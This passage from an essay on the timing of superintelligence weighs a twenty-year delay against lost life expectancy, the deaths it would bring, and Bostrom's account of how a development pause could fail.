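Waiting twenty years seems worthwhile. Compared with the best date for people alive now, it reduces their life expectancy by about a tenth but raises humanity's chance of survival from 81% to 92%. Waiting another eighteen years would reduce their life expectancy far more and add only three percentage points to the chance of survival. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* similarly found that, with a starting risk of 20%, the best delay would rise from eight months to eleven years if people gave up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations.

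The average doesn't show how unevenly the harm would be distributed. At today's rate, about 660 million people would die in the additional ten and a half years, most of them old or ill. Delegates who gave priority to the worst-off would object, and they might ask for much more spending on medicine for the old in return for their votes.

The bargain also assumes that the delay makes superintelligence safer. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Work might continue in secret or move to the military, computers might improve so much that progress became explosive when the pause ended, or a temporary ban might become permanent. He prefers that the leading developer use its lead over its rivals to pause, because such a pause needs no new authority to enforce it and ends when the rivals catch up. But he says any such lead is now only a few months, so a twenty-year delay would need an international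 agreement. If the agreement only moved the work to less careful developers, both the person-affecting and the impersonal delegates should vote against it.
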